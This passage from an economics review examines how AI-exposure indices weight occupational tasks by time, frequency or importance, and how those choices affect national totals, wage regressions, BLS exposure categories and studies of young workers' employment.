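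The three-task job from the previous section shows how much this choice can matter. Suppose the model ranks the annual report as longest, the daily analysis second and the queries last, and ε is 15 minutes. The table also shows the result for a second objective that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried, which maximizes the smallest daily time of any task and so favors even shares.

| Task | Times a day | Share with the widest gap | Share with the most even split | True share |
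|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer queries | 7 | 0% | 33.3% | 25.0% |
| Do the daily analysis | 1 | 3.6% | 33.3% | 62.5% |
| Write the annual report | 1/260 | 96.4% | 33.3% | 12.5% |

Both sets of shares satisfy every constraint. Even when the frequencies and the ranking are correct, they barely constrain the shares, so the shares depend mostly on the objective. With the widest gap, each report would take 1,755 hours, nearly the whole working year.

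The program may have no solution when an occupation has many tasks. Suppose an occupation has 20 tasks, each done every other day, and ε is five minutes. The shortest possible durations are then 0, 5, 10 and so on up to 95 minutes, which take an average of 475 minutes a day, more than the 420 available. In such cases, the researchers drop the ranking constraints one task at a time, starting with the shortest, until the program has a solution. They had to do this in 64% of occupations.

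Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues would drop two tasks from the ranking in the 20-task example. The other 18 need at least 382.5 minutes, which leaves 37.5 minutes a day for the objective to assign. With the widest gap, the longest task gets all 37.5 minutes and makes up 19% of the day, and three tasks get no time. With the most even split, the longest task makes up 10.6%, and every task gets at least about two minutes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that dropping constraints leaves so few solutions that the objective hardly matters. It matters much less here than in the three-task job, but changing it can still nearly double the longest task's share.

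### What the workers checked

To test the durations, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recruited workers in five occupations through Prolific, an online research panel. After learning what counted as one occurrence of a task, the workers compared pairs of tasks from their own occupation, as GPT-5.2 had done. They could then edit the resulting ranking. The researchers excluded people who failed an attention check, got more than one of eight easy practice questions wrong, or contradicted themselves on more than two of five repeated pairs. This left 10 or 11 workers in each occupation.

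The table shows Kendall's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order, −1 when one reverses the other and 0 when they are unrelated. The third column compares the program's ranking of durations with the workers' combined ranking. The last column gives the average correlation between a single worker's ranking and the combined one.

| Occupation | Workers kept, of those recruited | Program and workers | One worker and all workers |
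|---|---|---|---|
| Human resources managers | 10 of 15 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants | 10 of 23 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Lawyers | 10 of 16 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Software developers | 11 of 14 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Customer service representatives | 11 of 18 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

A correlation of 0.50 means that three-quarters of task pairs are in the same order in both rankings, and 0.66 means that 83% are. The correlation was statistically significant for every occupation except customer service representatives, where it narrowly missed. In three of the five occupations, the program matched the combined ranking at least as well as a typical worker did, even though each worker's answers had helped form that ranking. This is good evidence that a language model can rank office tasks by how long they take about as well as the people who do them.

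The workers checked the ranking of durations but not the time shares, and nobody asked them how many hours they spend on any task. The three-task job shows that the same task can have a time share of 96% or 33% even when the ranking is perfect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues avoided asking about hours because they expected real differences between workers to be hard to tell apart from errors in the estimates. That is a fair concern for small errors, but even ten rough answers would reveal an error as large as the 96%.

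All five occupations also consist mostly of office work. The check did not cover massage therapists, forest workers or others with physical jobs, whose exposure figures depend on GPT-5.2's estimates of how long physical tasks take.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested separately how much the time estimates could vary within the constraints. They set the objective aside and searched for the solutions that differed most from their own, measuring the difference as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each task's daily hours. In the average occupation, the largest difference they found was 1.50 hours, and in the most extreme one it was 6.05. Moving one hour from one task to another gives a difference of √2, so a difference of 1.50 means that at least 1.06 hours changed tasks, or 15% of the seven-hour day. In the most extreme occupation, at least 4.3 hours did, or 61%. If that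 time moved from exposed tasks to unexposed ones, exposure would fall by the same number of percentage points. The researchers call the set of possible solutions small when they describe this test, but "non-negligible" when they list the method's limitations.

They also compared their time shares with the ones Tamkin and McCrory got from Claude for 16,510 tasks. The rank correlation was 0.55, so the two methods put the tasks in a broadly similar order. This is weaker support than it seems, because both sets come from language models and the researchers chose their 70% probability cutoff from four candidates partly for its high correlation with Tamkin and McCrory's estimates.

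A regression of one set of shares on the other explains only 24% of the variation. The program's estimates rise by 5.29 hours a day for each additional unit of Claude's share, whereas identical shares would give 7. The program's shares vary more than Claude's, although Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that they are somewhat more even. A regression's slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations. The correlation here is 0.49, so the ratio is 10.9 hours, or about 1.55 after dividing by 7. The slope is below 7 only because the two sets of shares agree loosely. The wider spread fits the bias that Tamkin and McCrory found in Claude's estimates, but an objective that exaggerates differences in length could also produce it.

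### What time weights do to exposure

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues scored tasks with an updated version of the 2023 rubric and averaged the scores once with core weights and once with their time shares. Compared with core weights, time weights lower measured exposure in most occupations and raise it in the most exposed ones. The table shows some of the changes.

| Occupation | Share of tasks exposed | Share of time exposed | Top 25 |
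|---|---|---|---|
| Massage therapists | 44% | 16% | in neither |
| Forest and conservation workers | 29% | 4% | in neither |
| Insurance claims and policy processing clerks | 80% | 68% | by tasks only |
| Customer service representatives | 83% | 78% | by tasks only |
| Information security engineers | 75% | 82% | by tasks only |
| Data entry keyers | 77% | 94% | in both |
| Actuaries | 37% | 89% | by time only |
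| Judicial law clerks | 39% | 91% | by time only |
| Training and development managers | 35% | 89% | by time only |

Forest workers spend most of their day running machinery, cutting trees and maintaining campsites. AI can help them tally trees and check regulations, but those tasks are quick. Actuaries, by contrast, spend little time on the tasks AI can't speed up, such as negotiating terms or testifying before public agencies.

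Of the 25 occupations most exposed by tasks, 11 drop out of the top 25 when time shares are the weights. Nine of the 11 are clerical or customer service jobs, and the occupations that enter the top 25 include economists, statisticians and credit analysts. The researchers explain that clerks spend little time on quick transactions, such as updating a record or answering an inquiry, compared with a few tasks that need judgment or personal contact.

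This explains only part of the change. Seven of the 11 occupations became less exposed, but the other four, including bookkeeping clerks and information security engineers, became more exposed. Those four dropped off the list because the exposure of analytical jobs rose more. The twenty-fifth occupation on the list is 73% exposed when measured by tasks and 87% when measured by time. Some clerical occupations are still on the list, including data entry keyers, payroll clerks and typists.

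The 25 least exposed occupations are the same with either set of weights, probably because AI can help with few or none of their tasks. The link between exposure and skills also changes little. O*NET's ratings of about ten basic skills, such as reading and mathematics, explain 74% of the variation in exposure with core weights and 70% with time weights.

Some of the largest changes are questionable. By these figures, training and development managers spend nine-tenths of the day on about a third of their tasks, which is surprising for a management job. The objective gives any spare time to the task that the model ranks longest, so if AI can help with that task, the occupation's exposure rises. The researchers note that several analytical occupations on the new list have only one or two exposed tasks. Their top 25 may therefore depend on how the program treats a few tasks.

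When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recalculated exposure with the second objective, which picks the most even split, the proportion of occupations above any given level of exposure hardly changed. Their general finding, that time weights widen the gap between the least and most exposed occupations, therefore doesn't depend on the objective. The figure for a particular occupation might still depend on it, because occupations can swap exposure levels without changing the overall distribution.

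### Frequency against the estimated time shares

The same time shares provide the most direct evidence against using frequency as a stand-in for time. The two were significantly correlated in only 131 of 876 occupations, where chance alone would produce about 44. The significant correlations averaged −0.317, so in those occupations more frequent tasks usually took a smaller share of time. With about 20 tasks, a correlation has to be stronger than roughly 0.32 in either direction to be significant. The 131 therefore probably include a few positive correlations, and many of the other 745 occupations could have modest ones that the test missed.

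The lack of a relationship between frequency and time share is surprising because the method calculates time share by multiplying frequency by duration. If duration were unrelated to frequency, more frequent tasks would usually have larger shares. For the relationship to vanish, the estimated durations must fall about as fast as frequency rises. This could be partly because rare tasks do tend to take longer. GPT-5.2 may also have overestimated how long rare tasks take, despite the instruction to ignore frequency.

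The objective probably contributes to the negative relationship as well. It gives the shortest task no time and the longest task all the spare time, regardless of how often workers do them. Short tasks, such as calls and queries, are often the frequent ones. In the three-task job, the widest gap ranks the tasks by time in the reverse order of their frequency, a correlation of −1. The most even split gives all three the same time, and the negative relationship disappears.

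The effect is smaller in occupations with many tasks, but it could still matter. Among 20 tasks, the longest or the shortest task appears in 37 of the 190 pairs. If the objective reversed the order of all 37, the correlation would fall by 0.39, which is the most these two tasks could lower it. Their real effect is surely smaller, but the objective also gives no time to dropped tasks, which could lower the correlation further.

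Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the second objective only to recalculate the distribution of exposure. They don't report the correlation with frequency under that objective, so their results don't show whether the negative relationship would hold.

Their result for frequency multiplied by importance adds to the doubt because it was much better, with a significant match to the time ranking in 575 occupations. In at least 444 of those, frequency alone did not match the ranking. Leaving out supplemental tasks may explain the difference, or the two comparisons may have used different versions of the frequency data.

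The −0.317 is therefore weak evidence that frequent tasks take up less of the working day than rare ones. It is more believable that frequency predicts time poorly, since that fits what is known about rare tasks, but the strength of this finding also depends on the linear program. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues have released their code, so anyone could repeat the comparison with the second objective, or rank the tasks by Claude's time shares, which involve no linear program.

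## From occupation scores to workers and wages

An occupation's exposure score does not measure how many people do the job or what they earn, whichever task weights a researcher chooses. Employment and wage figures come from government surveys with their own lists of occupations, so researchers must match those lists to O*NET's before they can calculate a national total. The matching combines some occupations and drops others.

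### Matching the codes

The last two digits of an O*NET code split some of the official six-digit occupations. Critical care nurses and acute care nurses, for example, have their own task lists but share a six-digit code with registered nurses. To use the official figures, a researcher has to combine these occupations' scores without official head counts to weight them by.

A simple average across detailed occupations can badly misstate the average worker's exposure. Suppose two detailed occupations share a code, one with 90% of the workers and an exposure of 20%, and the other with 10% of the workers and an exposure of 80%. The simple average is 50%, but the average worker's exposure is 26%.

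Bouquet and Sheffi took individual workers' hours and pay from the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's yearly survey of about 3.5 million households. The survey has its own occupation codes, so they pooled the tasks of all the O*NET occupations that match each census code and rescaled the task shares to add up to 1. They don't mention weighting by employment in this step, so each O*NET occupation appears to count equally, regardless of how many people work in it.

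Bouquet and Sheffi began the matching with the 661 occupations whose task ratings were precise enough to keep, and ended with 290 census groups. The number of tasks fell from 11,775 to 8,492. Merging occupations would have kept nearly all the tasks, so some occupations must have dropped out completely. The 290 groups cover 65.3% of US labor input, measured in hours, but only 60.8% of pay, so a full-time worker in the missing occupations earns about a fifth more, on average, than one in the remaining groups. When they converted the census groups to an older set of codes to compare their results with earlier indices, only 218 occupations with 45.7% of labor input were left.

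### Adding up hours and pay

A simple head count gives a part-time cashier the same weight as a full-time accountant. Bouquet and Sheffi count full-time equivalents instead:

full-time equivalents = usual hours per week × weeks worked per year / 2,080

Someone who works 20 hours a week all year counts as half a full-time equivalent. The 139.5 million wage and salary workers in the data come to 128.0 million full-time equivalents, and 83.6 million of these are in the 290 groups.

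If L is an occupation's labor input in full-time equivalents, B its wage bill and E its exposure, the national figures are

exposed share of labor = (L₁E₁ + L₂E₂ + …) / (L₁ + L₂ + …)

exposed share of pay = (B₁E₁ + B₂E₂ + …) / (B₁ + B₂ + …)

The same sums apply to a single class of task, where E is the share of the occupation in that class. The table shows Bouquet and Sheffi's results for the 2023 labels, with their frequency shares as task weights. The last column is their total pay for each class divided by its full-time equivalents.

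| Class of task | Share of labor input | Share of wage bill | Pay per full-time worker (1999 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not exposed (E0) | 42.9% | 33.6% | $29,400 |
| Exposed to a chatbot alone (E1) | 15.0% | 15.1% | $37,700 |
| Exposed with added software (E2) | 42.0% | 51.2% | $45,700 |

Tasks that need AI-equipped software (E2) make up a larger share of pay than of labor because they are concentrated in well-paid occupations. Manual tasks, by contrast, account for 63.5% of the labor in E0. If only E1 tasks count, national exposure is about 15% of both labor and pay. With half credit for E2 tasks, it is 36% of labor and 41% of pay, and with full credit it is 57% and 66%.

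The published standard errors of these shares are 0.4 percentage points or less, which makes the totals look more certain than they are. Random errors in thousands of survey answers mostly cancel out in a national sum, but systematic errors do not. For example, if chatbot tasks tend to be short, frequency shares overstate E1 in most occupations.

The missing occupations add more uncertainty to a national estimate than sampling error does. E2 tasks in the 290 groups account for about 27% of all US labor input. The national share would be that 27% if none of the missing work were in E2, and 62% if all of it were. For pay, the limits are 31% and 70%. The true shares are unlikely to be near either limit, but a national estimate needs an assumption about the missing occupations.

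A few tasks have a large effect on the totals. When Bouquet and Sheffi ranked tasks by how much labor each takes up across the economy, the top 1% (85 tasks) accounted for 18.3% of labor input and the top 5% (425 tasks) for 44.9%. Each of the top 85 takes up 0.2% of national labor on average, or about 180,000 full-time workers, so moving just one from E0 to E1 can noticeably change the total. Asking people who do these jobs to check a few hundred labels would therefore be a cheap way to improve national estimates, although the ranking depends on task frequency and may miss long, rare tasks.

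Dividing an occupation's wage bill by task shares also assumes that every hour in the job earns the same pay. Bouquet and Sheffi call their split a proportional imputation and do not present it as an estimate of what each task pays. Suppose a law firm has a partner who earns $400,000 and an associate who earns $100,000, both full-time. Reviewing documents takes 20% of the partner's time and 80% of the associate's, so it takes half of the firm's hours. The method would assign it half of the firm's pay, or $250,000, but the firm actually pays $160,000 for it, or 32%. The method overstates the pay for work that AI can speed up if junior staff do most of that work, and understates it if senior staff do.

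### Counting workers above a cut-off

Headline figures for "exposed workers" usually include everyone in occupations that score above a cut-off, often 0.5. Changing the credit given to E2 tasks, for example, can make this count jump if many people work in occupations close to the cut-off, while average exposure changes smoothly.

Mouchel and colleagues found jumps of this kind when they gave their models evidence about AI, survey ratings and instructions to split tasks into parts. In the calibrated version of their index, these additions moved 136 occupations from above 0.5 to below it and none the other way. All 19.8 million workers in those occupations moved below 0.5 as well.

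A count and an average can move in opposite directions. Mouchel and colleagues divided workers into fifths by their occupation's median wage. The table compares the lowest-paid and highest-paid fifths, with half credit for E2 tasks.

| Measure | 2023 labels | 2026 index, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Average exposure, lowest-paid fifth | 0.177 | 0.086 |
| Average exposure, highest-paid fifth | 0.498 | 0.418 |
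| Workers above 0.5, lowest-paid fifth | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| Workers above 0.5, highest-paid fifth | 34.2% | 38.4% |

Among the highest-paid workers, average exposure fell but the share above the cut-off rose. General pediatricians, for example, were already below the cut-off, so their fall from 0.48 to 0.05 lowered the average without changing the share. An occupation that rose from 0.48 to 0.52 would have raised the average only slightly but moved all its workers above the cut-off.

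Inequality also looks different under the two measures. The gap in average exposure between the highest-paid and lowest-paid fifths of workers hardly changed, from 0.32 with the 2023 labels to 0.33 with the new index. But workers in the highest-paid fifth were about 7 times as likely as those in the lowest-paid fifth to be above the 0.5 cut-off with the 2023 labels, and about 77 times as likely with the new index. A retraining program that admitted only people in occupations above 0.5 would enroll almost nobody from the lowest-paid fifth.

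An average is a better summary of how much work AI could affect than a count of workers above a cut-off. A count is useful for deciding who qualifies for a program, but the cut-off should be justified, and a table with several cut-offs would show how much the count depends on that choice. Mouchel and colleagues' counts also use employment figures from May 2021, so they combine the AI of 2026 with the job mix of 2021.

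### The Bureau of Labor Statistics categories

In August 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published AI exposure categories alongside its ten-year employment projections. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) sort 831 occupations into four groups (low, moderate, high and very high), with no fixed score separating the groups.

The categories combine five outside sources. According to the trade publication TechInformed, three estimate theoretical exposure by comparing what AI can do with an occupation's tasks or abilities, and two use observed activity on Claude and Microsoft Copilot. BLS converts the scores from each source to percentile ranks, so an occupation at the 80th percentile is more exposed than 80% of the others. It then takes each occupation's median rank for theoretical exposure and for observed use, and uses a clustering method to group occupations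 with similar pairs of medians. BLS filled in 211 missing values.

Ranks put the five sources on a common scale, whereas an average of their raw scores would mean little. The median also limits the effect of one outlying source. If the three theoretical ranks are 90, 85 and 20, the median is 85. Observed use has only two sources, so the median is their midpoint and doesn't offer this protection. An occupation that ranks 90th on Claude and 10th on Copilot gets a 50, which is far from both ranks. The sources are also not independent, since Anthropic's measure filters out tasks that the 2023 labels rate as unexposed.

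Because the categories are based on ranks, they don't show how much of a job AI can help with. If AI became able to help with twice as much of every job, every rank would stay the same. TechInformed reports that 206 occupations, about a quarter of the total, are in the "very high" group, but this doesn't mean that a quarter of occupations passed an absolute threshold. BLS warns that its categories are relative and do not imply a high or low level of exposure. Counting the workers in the "very high" group would also bring back the problem with cut-offs, because an occupation on the edge of a cluster could change groups if a missing value were filled in differently.

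BLS lists other limits. The theoretical sources are based on AI capabilities from no later than mid-2023, and most of the sources leave out image and video generation, so some visual occupations may rank too low. The observed sources may overrepresent early adopters. All five treat an occupation as a set of independent tasks, abilities or activities and don't account for bottlenecks.

BLS intends the categories for comparing occupations. It says they do not estimate the probability of AI adoption, worker replacement or future productivity, and do not distinguish automation from assistance. California's Employment Development Department is working to combine measures like these with state employment data to monitor changes in the labor market. Relative categories suit this use because the department can track the most exposed occupations without assuming what will happen to them.

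BLS makes its employment forecasts separately. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* explains that the forecasts assume technology will advance about as it has in the past. Staff adjust them for AI only where there is convincing evidence, and have used exposure estimates to choose which tasks and occupations to research first. BLS projects that by 2035 employment will fall by 5% for customer service representatives and grow by nearly 4% for web developers, though both occupations are in the very high exposure category.

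### Workers with the same job title

Every total so far gives all the workers in an occupation the same exposure, which may be good enough for some comparisons. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) ranks workers by the exposure of their jobs and finds that graduates are 25.3 percentile points above workers whose highest qualification is secondary. Occupation accounts for nearly all of the difference between education groups.

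People with the same job title differ in how much they use AI, and they can also do different work. O*NET's published ratings don't show how much their work differs. Suppose an occupation has four tasks, two of them exposed, and half of the workers do each task, all equally often. Half of the workers might do both exposed tasks and the other half both unexposed ones, so that exposure is 100% for the first group and 0% for the second. Or every worker might do one task of each kind and have an exposure of 50%. The published percentages are identical in both cases, because O*NET reports the answers for each task separately and not which tasks the same person does.

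A cut-off on occupation scores can leave out many highly exposed workers. If an occupation has a million workers and a score of 0.5, a count of workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 includes none of them, even if half a million have jobs made up entirely of exposed work.

Surveys that ask each worker about several parts of the job avoid this problem. Lewandowski, Madoń and Park (2025), in *Workers' Exposure to AI Across Development Stages*, used the OECD's international survey of adult skills (PIAAC), which asks people how often they do things such as write computer code, use spreadsheets and give presentations. They started from the ability-based index by Felten, Raj and Seamans. For American workers, they estimated how the answers to 18 of the survey's questions predict 35 O*NET abilities. They then applied the estimates to each person's answers, so two secretaries can get different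 scores if one uses spreadsheets every day and the other never does.

Across broad American occupation groups, the averages of these scores correlate at 0.91 with the original index. This supports the averages but does not test the differences between colleagues. O*NET gives one value for each ability in an occupation, so the estimates can only reflect how occupations differ. The method assumes that a secretary who uses spreadsheets more than other secretaries differs from them in the same way that a spreadsheet-heavy occupation differs from other occupations. This is plausible for computer use, but nobody has shown that it holds for every question.

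### Using American tasks in other countries

Most countries have nothing like O*NET, so researchers often borrow it. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe how researchers use tables that match occupation codes to extend American task data to other countries, and suggest PIAAC as a complement for advanced economies. Borrowing O*NET adds errors from the matching and from assuming that people with the same job title do the same work everywhere.

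The matching can take several steps. When ONS applied O*NET to the UK, it found no direct mapping between the two countries' occupation codes. It converted O*NET's codes to the standard American ones, then to the international classification, and then to the British one. For the last step, it had to build its own mapping from an index of about 30,000 British job titles. In its example, one international code covers six job titles for electricians, which belong to three British occupations. The table shows three ways to divide the code among them.

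| Job titles | Most common match only | In proportion to titles | Rare matches removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle electricians (3 titles) | 100% | 50% | 60% |
| Marine electricians (2 titles) | 0% | 33% | 40% |
| Aircraft electricians (1 title) | 0% | 17% | 0% |

ONS used the last method, which avoids spreading data to unlikely matches but still finds data for every British occupation. The index lists job titles without the number of people who hold them, so ONS had to treat every title as equally common. If most electricians under this code worked on aircraft, all three methods would still give aircraft electricians the smallest share or none. ONS then took a simple average of all the American figures assigned to each British occupation, so the average can include jobs that few British workers do.

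Even with a perfect code table, the British figures would be based partly on American working conditions. ONS acknowledges that its estimates partly reflect US regulation and economic conditions. The British data supply only the number of workers in each occupation and their hours.

This matters more the further a country's working methods are from American ones. If every accountant in the world has the American score, countries can differ in exposure only through their mix of jobs. Lewandowski and colleagues calculated worker-level scores for 53 countries from PIAAC and similar surveys, and found that the mix of jobs explains about 22% of the variation between countries, while differences in workers' tasks explain the other 78%. Workers in low-income countries were about 0.8 US standard deviations less exposed than workers in high-income countries, largely because people in the same occupation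 did different work. Differences in the use of computers and communication technology accounted for 24% to 45% of the variation across countries. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that earlier global studies, which gave an occupation the same exposure everywhere, overestimated exposure in low- and middle-income countries.

The direction of that error is easy to believe, since a clerk who works on paper has less for a chatbot to speed up. Its size is less certain. The links between survey answers and abilities come from American workers, and most of the surveys date from before ChatGPT. The survey for many of the poorer countries covers only cities, so Lewandowski and colleagues left out farmers everywhere. For 55 countries without surveys, they predicted exposure from national characteristics.

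Lewandowski and colleagues' method can't correct a frequency-weighted score for another country. It works because many occupations share the same abilities, but most O*NET tasks each belong to only one occupation. The researchers could not rebuild the 2023 scores from PIAAC in the same way. A researcher who wanted Polish or Kenyan task weights would have to ask workers there which tasks they do, how often and for how long.

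## Testing the measures against pay and employment

Researchers have no recorded working hours to compare their figures with, so they check them indirectly, mainly against pay and employment. A match between exposure and an outcome doesn't show whether the task scores or the task weights are right. To test the weights, a researcher has to keep the task scores or labels fixed and change only the weights. Bouquet and Sheffi did this with wages. Most employment studies instead use a single exposure index with its existing weights.

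### Pay under four sets of weights

Bouquet and Sheffi asked whether people earn more in occupations where a few tasks make up most of the work. They used the hourly pay of 838,747 workers from the 2024 American Community Survey. For each of 290 occupations, they measured what they call specialization, which is how unevenly the work is divided among tasks, with a Gini coefficient. It is 0 if every task has the same share and 1 if a single task makes up the whole job. The average occupation scores 0.355.

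Their full regression has this form:

log pay = a × specialization + b × routine share + c × specialization × routine share + d × log(number of tasks) + controls

The routine share is the total weight of the tasks that a language model labeled routine. The controls are sex, age, education and industry.

Pay is about 8.5% higher for each standard deviation of specialization when frequency shares are the weights and the regression includes no other task measure. The difference falls to about 6% once the regression includes the routine share. It is about 10% in occupations with routine work two standard deviations below the average, and indistinguishable from zero in those two standard deviations above it. Bouquet and Sheffi suggest that concentrating on a few complex tasks reflects expertise, while concentrating on a few standardized ones does not.

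They then repeated the full regression with three other sets of weights. The table gives differences in log pay, which are close to percentage differences, with standard errors in brackets.

| Task weights | Per standard deviation of specialization | Per standard deviation of routine share | Variation in pay explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency shares | +6.3% (1.4) | −10.2% (1.4) | 33.6% |
| Importance | −4.2% (1.8) | −12.3% (1.7) | 33.6% |
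| Relevance | −2.6% (1.6) | −12.1% (1.8) | 33.4% |
| Core tasks count double | −2.3% (1.6) | −12.4% (1.7) | 33.4% |

The link between specialization and pay is positive with frequency shares and clearly negative with importance weights. With relevance weights it is negative but only marginally significant, and with core weights it could be zero. A researcher's conclusion about specialization therefore depends on which weights they use.

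Bouquet and Sheffi go further and take the change of sign as evidence that the O*NET ratings fail to capture how workers divide their labor. But they also write that specialization could raise or lower pay, because a job concentrated on a few tasks might be deskilled factory work or deep expertise. If either sign is plausible, a positive one is little reason to trust the frequency shares.

The Gini coefficient also ignores which task has which share. If a job's three tasks have shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, the job would look just as specialized with the first and last shares swapped. Frequency shares could therefore give the most weight to the wrong task in every occupation without changing the 8.5% figure. Exposure scores would change, because they depend on whether the heavily weighted tasks are the ones AI can help with.

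The routine share is more like an exposure score, since both add up the weights of tasks with a particular label. Its link with pay is nearly the same under all four sets of weights, and all four explain pay about equally well. The wage test therefore doesn't distinguish between the weights on the measure most like exposure.

Measuring by frequency can also make a job look more concentrated than the worker's time is. In the earlier three-task job of queries, daily analysis and an annual report, the Gini coefficient is 0.89 by frequency and 0.50 by time. Many well-paid jobs probably combine quick daily tasks with rare, lengthy ones such as budgets and reports. These jobs would look specialized by frequency even if their hours were spread quite evenly, and this alone could produce a positive link between measured specialization and pay.

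Everyone in an occupation has the same task measures, so the comparison rests on 290 occupations and the large number of workers adds less certainty than it seems to. Bouquet and Sheffi describe the results as associations, not causal effects. They suggest checking task durations against the American Time Use Survey, in which people report how they spent a day, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the survey's categories are too coarse to separate individual work tasks.

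### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known employment result concerns people at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly records from ADP, the largest US provider of payroll software. They ranked occupations by the 2023 scores of Eloundou and colleagues, divided them into five groups, and tracked employment in each group by age. The scores weight tasks equally or by whether they are core to the occupation, so the ranking doesn't account for how often workers do each task.

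Between late 2022 and September 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 6%, while employment of older workers in those occupations rose by 6% to 9%. Some of this could reflect trouble at firms that hire many young office workers, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared groups within the same firm in the same month, which removes any shock that affects all of a firm's staff equally. Employment of the youngest workers in the most exposed occupations still fell by 16% relative to workers their age in the least exposed ones. The differences for other age groups were much smaller and not statistically significant.

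The three economists updated the figures in August 2026, in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. By June 2026, employment of young workers in exposed occupations was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed ones. This figure compares the two groups directly. Employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three, and 0.89/1.10 is 0.81. The 19% isn't comparable with the earlier 16%, which allows for changes at each firm. Measured the same way as the 19%, the gap was 15% in the data to July 2025. Estimates that allow for changes in each firm's hiring still show a gap in the same direction, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that these estimates have become more sensitive to how the regression is set up.

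The gap comes mainly from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and there is no sign of widespread job loss. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) follow 25,000 firms that stayed with ADP for five years and employed 4.6 million workers with known occupations in November 2022. Across all ages, employment has since grown by 1.1% a year in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 2.0% in the least exposed. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up only 7.4% of the sample, and the two most exposed fifths of occupations held 66% of its jobs. If young workers are spread across occupations like everyone else, a 19% shortfall among those in the two most exposed fifths equals just under 1% of all jobs in the sample.

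Employment of young workers fell or grew slowly in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to Claude, but employment showed no clear relationship with the share of use in which people work together with Claude. A general slump in office hiring would not obviously produce this difference, so it is better evidence for an effect of AI than the overall gap is.

### Results from household surveys

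Other researchers have used the Current Population Survey, which supplies the official unemployment rate. They disagree about whether unemployment has risen in exposed occupations.

Massenkoff and McCrory, economists at Anthropic, compared workers in the top quarter of observed exposure with workers who have none. They found that the unemployment gap between the two groups has barely changed since ChatGPT's release. They could have detected a change of about one percentage point, so they would have seen unemployment among exposed workers double from 3% to 6%, but not a rise to 3.5%.

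Anthropic's study found a sign of weaker hiring among young workers. The rate at which 22- to 25-year-olds started jobs in exposed occupations was 14% lower on average after ChatGPT's release than in 2022, while older workers saw no such fall. The result is barely statistically significant, and surveys can misrecord job changes. Young people who weren't hired may also have stayed in their old jobs or returned to school. The first version of the chart reversed the two groups' labels, and Anthropic corrected it in March 2026, according to TechInformed.

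Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, reached a gloomier conclusion from the same survey. They asked language models what percentage of each O*NET task AI could do at five stages, from machine learning before ChatGPT to agents that complete whole projects. They then averaged the percentages for each occupation, weighting tasks by relevance. Exposure for customer service representatives rose from about 50% with early chatbots to over 80% with models that reason step by step. Between October 2022–March 2023 and October 2024–March 2025, employment and hours fell and unemployment rose in occupations where exposure had grown more.

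Comparing each occupation with its own past removes permanent differences, such as construction always having higher unemployment than accounting. It doesn't remove the effects of other changes over the same two years. The survey is not designed to represent individual occupations, so Dominski and Lee left out those with too few respondents and checked that the results held with different minimum sample sizes.

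A third study of the survey, by Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag in 2025, found instead that unemployment had risen less for workers in more exposed occupations, according to a research review by Brookings, a Washington think tank. The broad conclusion held when they repeated the analysis with several exposure measures.

The Pew Research Center's latest figures are also hard to fit into a story of job loss. Smith (2026), in *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations*, compared employment in 2017–19 with employment from January 2023 to June 2026. Overall, employment grew faster in more exposed occupations. For each extra point of exposure, on a scale that Pew's chart shows from 0 to 3.5, men's employment grew by 6.3% and women's by 0.2%. Adkins (2026), in *Women's jobs show greater vulnerability to AI than men's*, gives the split by education:

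| Education | Men, per point of exposure | Women, per point of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| High school or less | +8.8% | −9.5% |
| Some college | +3.6% | −6.0% |
| Four-year degree or more | +0.8% | +0.7% |

A man and a woman in the same occupation have the same exposure score, so exposure alone can't explain why the signs differ. Men and women with the same education hold different jobs, and many other things affect those jobs. The comparison also spans the pandemic. Smith left out the data for 2020 to 2022, but the rise of remote work and the pandemic's other lasting effects still contribute to the difference between the two periods.

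The four main studies use different task weights as well as different scores:

| Study | Exposure score | Task weights | Direction of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 2023 scores | Equal, or core tasks count double | Young workers in exposed jobs fall behind |
| Massenkoff and McCrory | Observed use of Claude | Claude's estimates of time | No clear rise in unemployment, weaker hiring of the young |
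| Dominski and Lee | Models' estimates at five stages | Relevance | Employment falls, unemployment rises |
| Smith | Pew's own scores, from O*NET | Importance, in Pew's 2023 method | Employment grows faster, mainly for men |

Pew Research Center (2023) ranked occupations by how important highly exposed work activities were in them, and it didn't use frequency either. The studies also differ in their data, periods and outcomes, so the table doesn't show how much of the disagreement comes from the weights.

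### Interest rates, remote work and other explanations

Most exposed occupations are office jobs, many can be done from home, and they employ many graduates. Anything that changed employment in such jobs after 2022 would produce a correlation between exposure and employment, even if AI had no effect.

A simple model shows the difficulty. Suppose employment depends on AI exposure and on how easily people can do a job remotely:

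difference in employment growth = b × difference in exposure + c × difference in remote work

Suppose office jobs score 0.5 higher than other jobs on both AI exposure and remote work, and their employment growth is 20 percentage points lower. If b and c are the effects on growth of one more point of AI exposure and of remote work, then b + c = −40. The whole gap could come from AI (b = −40, c = 0), from remote work (b = 0, c = −40), or from any mixture. An index that recorded only whether people work at a desk would fit the employment data as well as a perfect measure of AI exposure, so the correlation can't show that the exposure scores are right.

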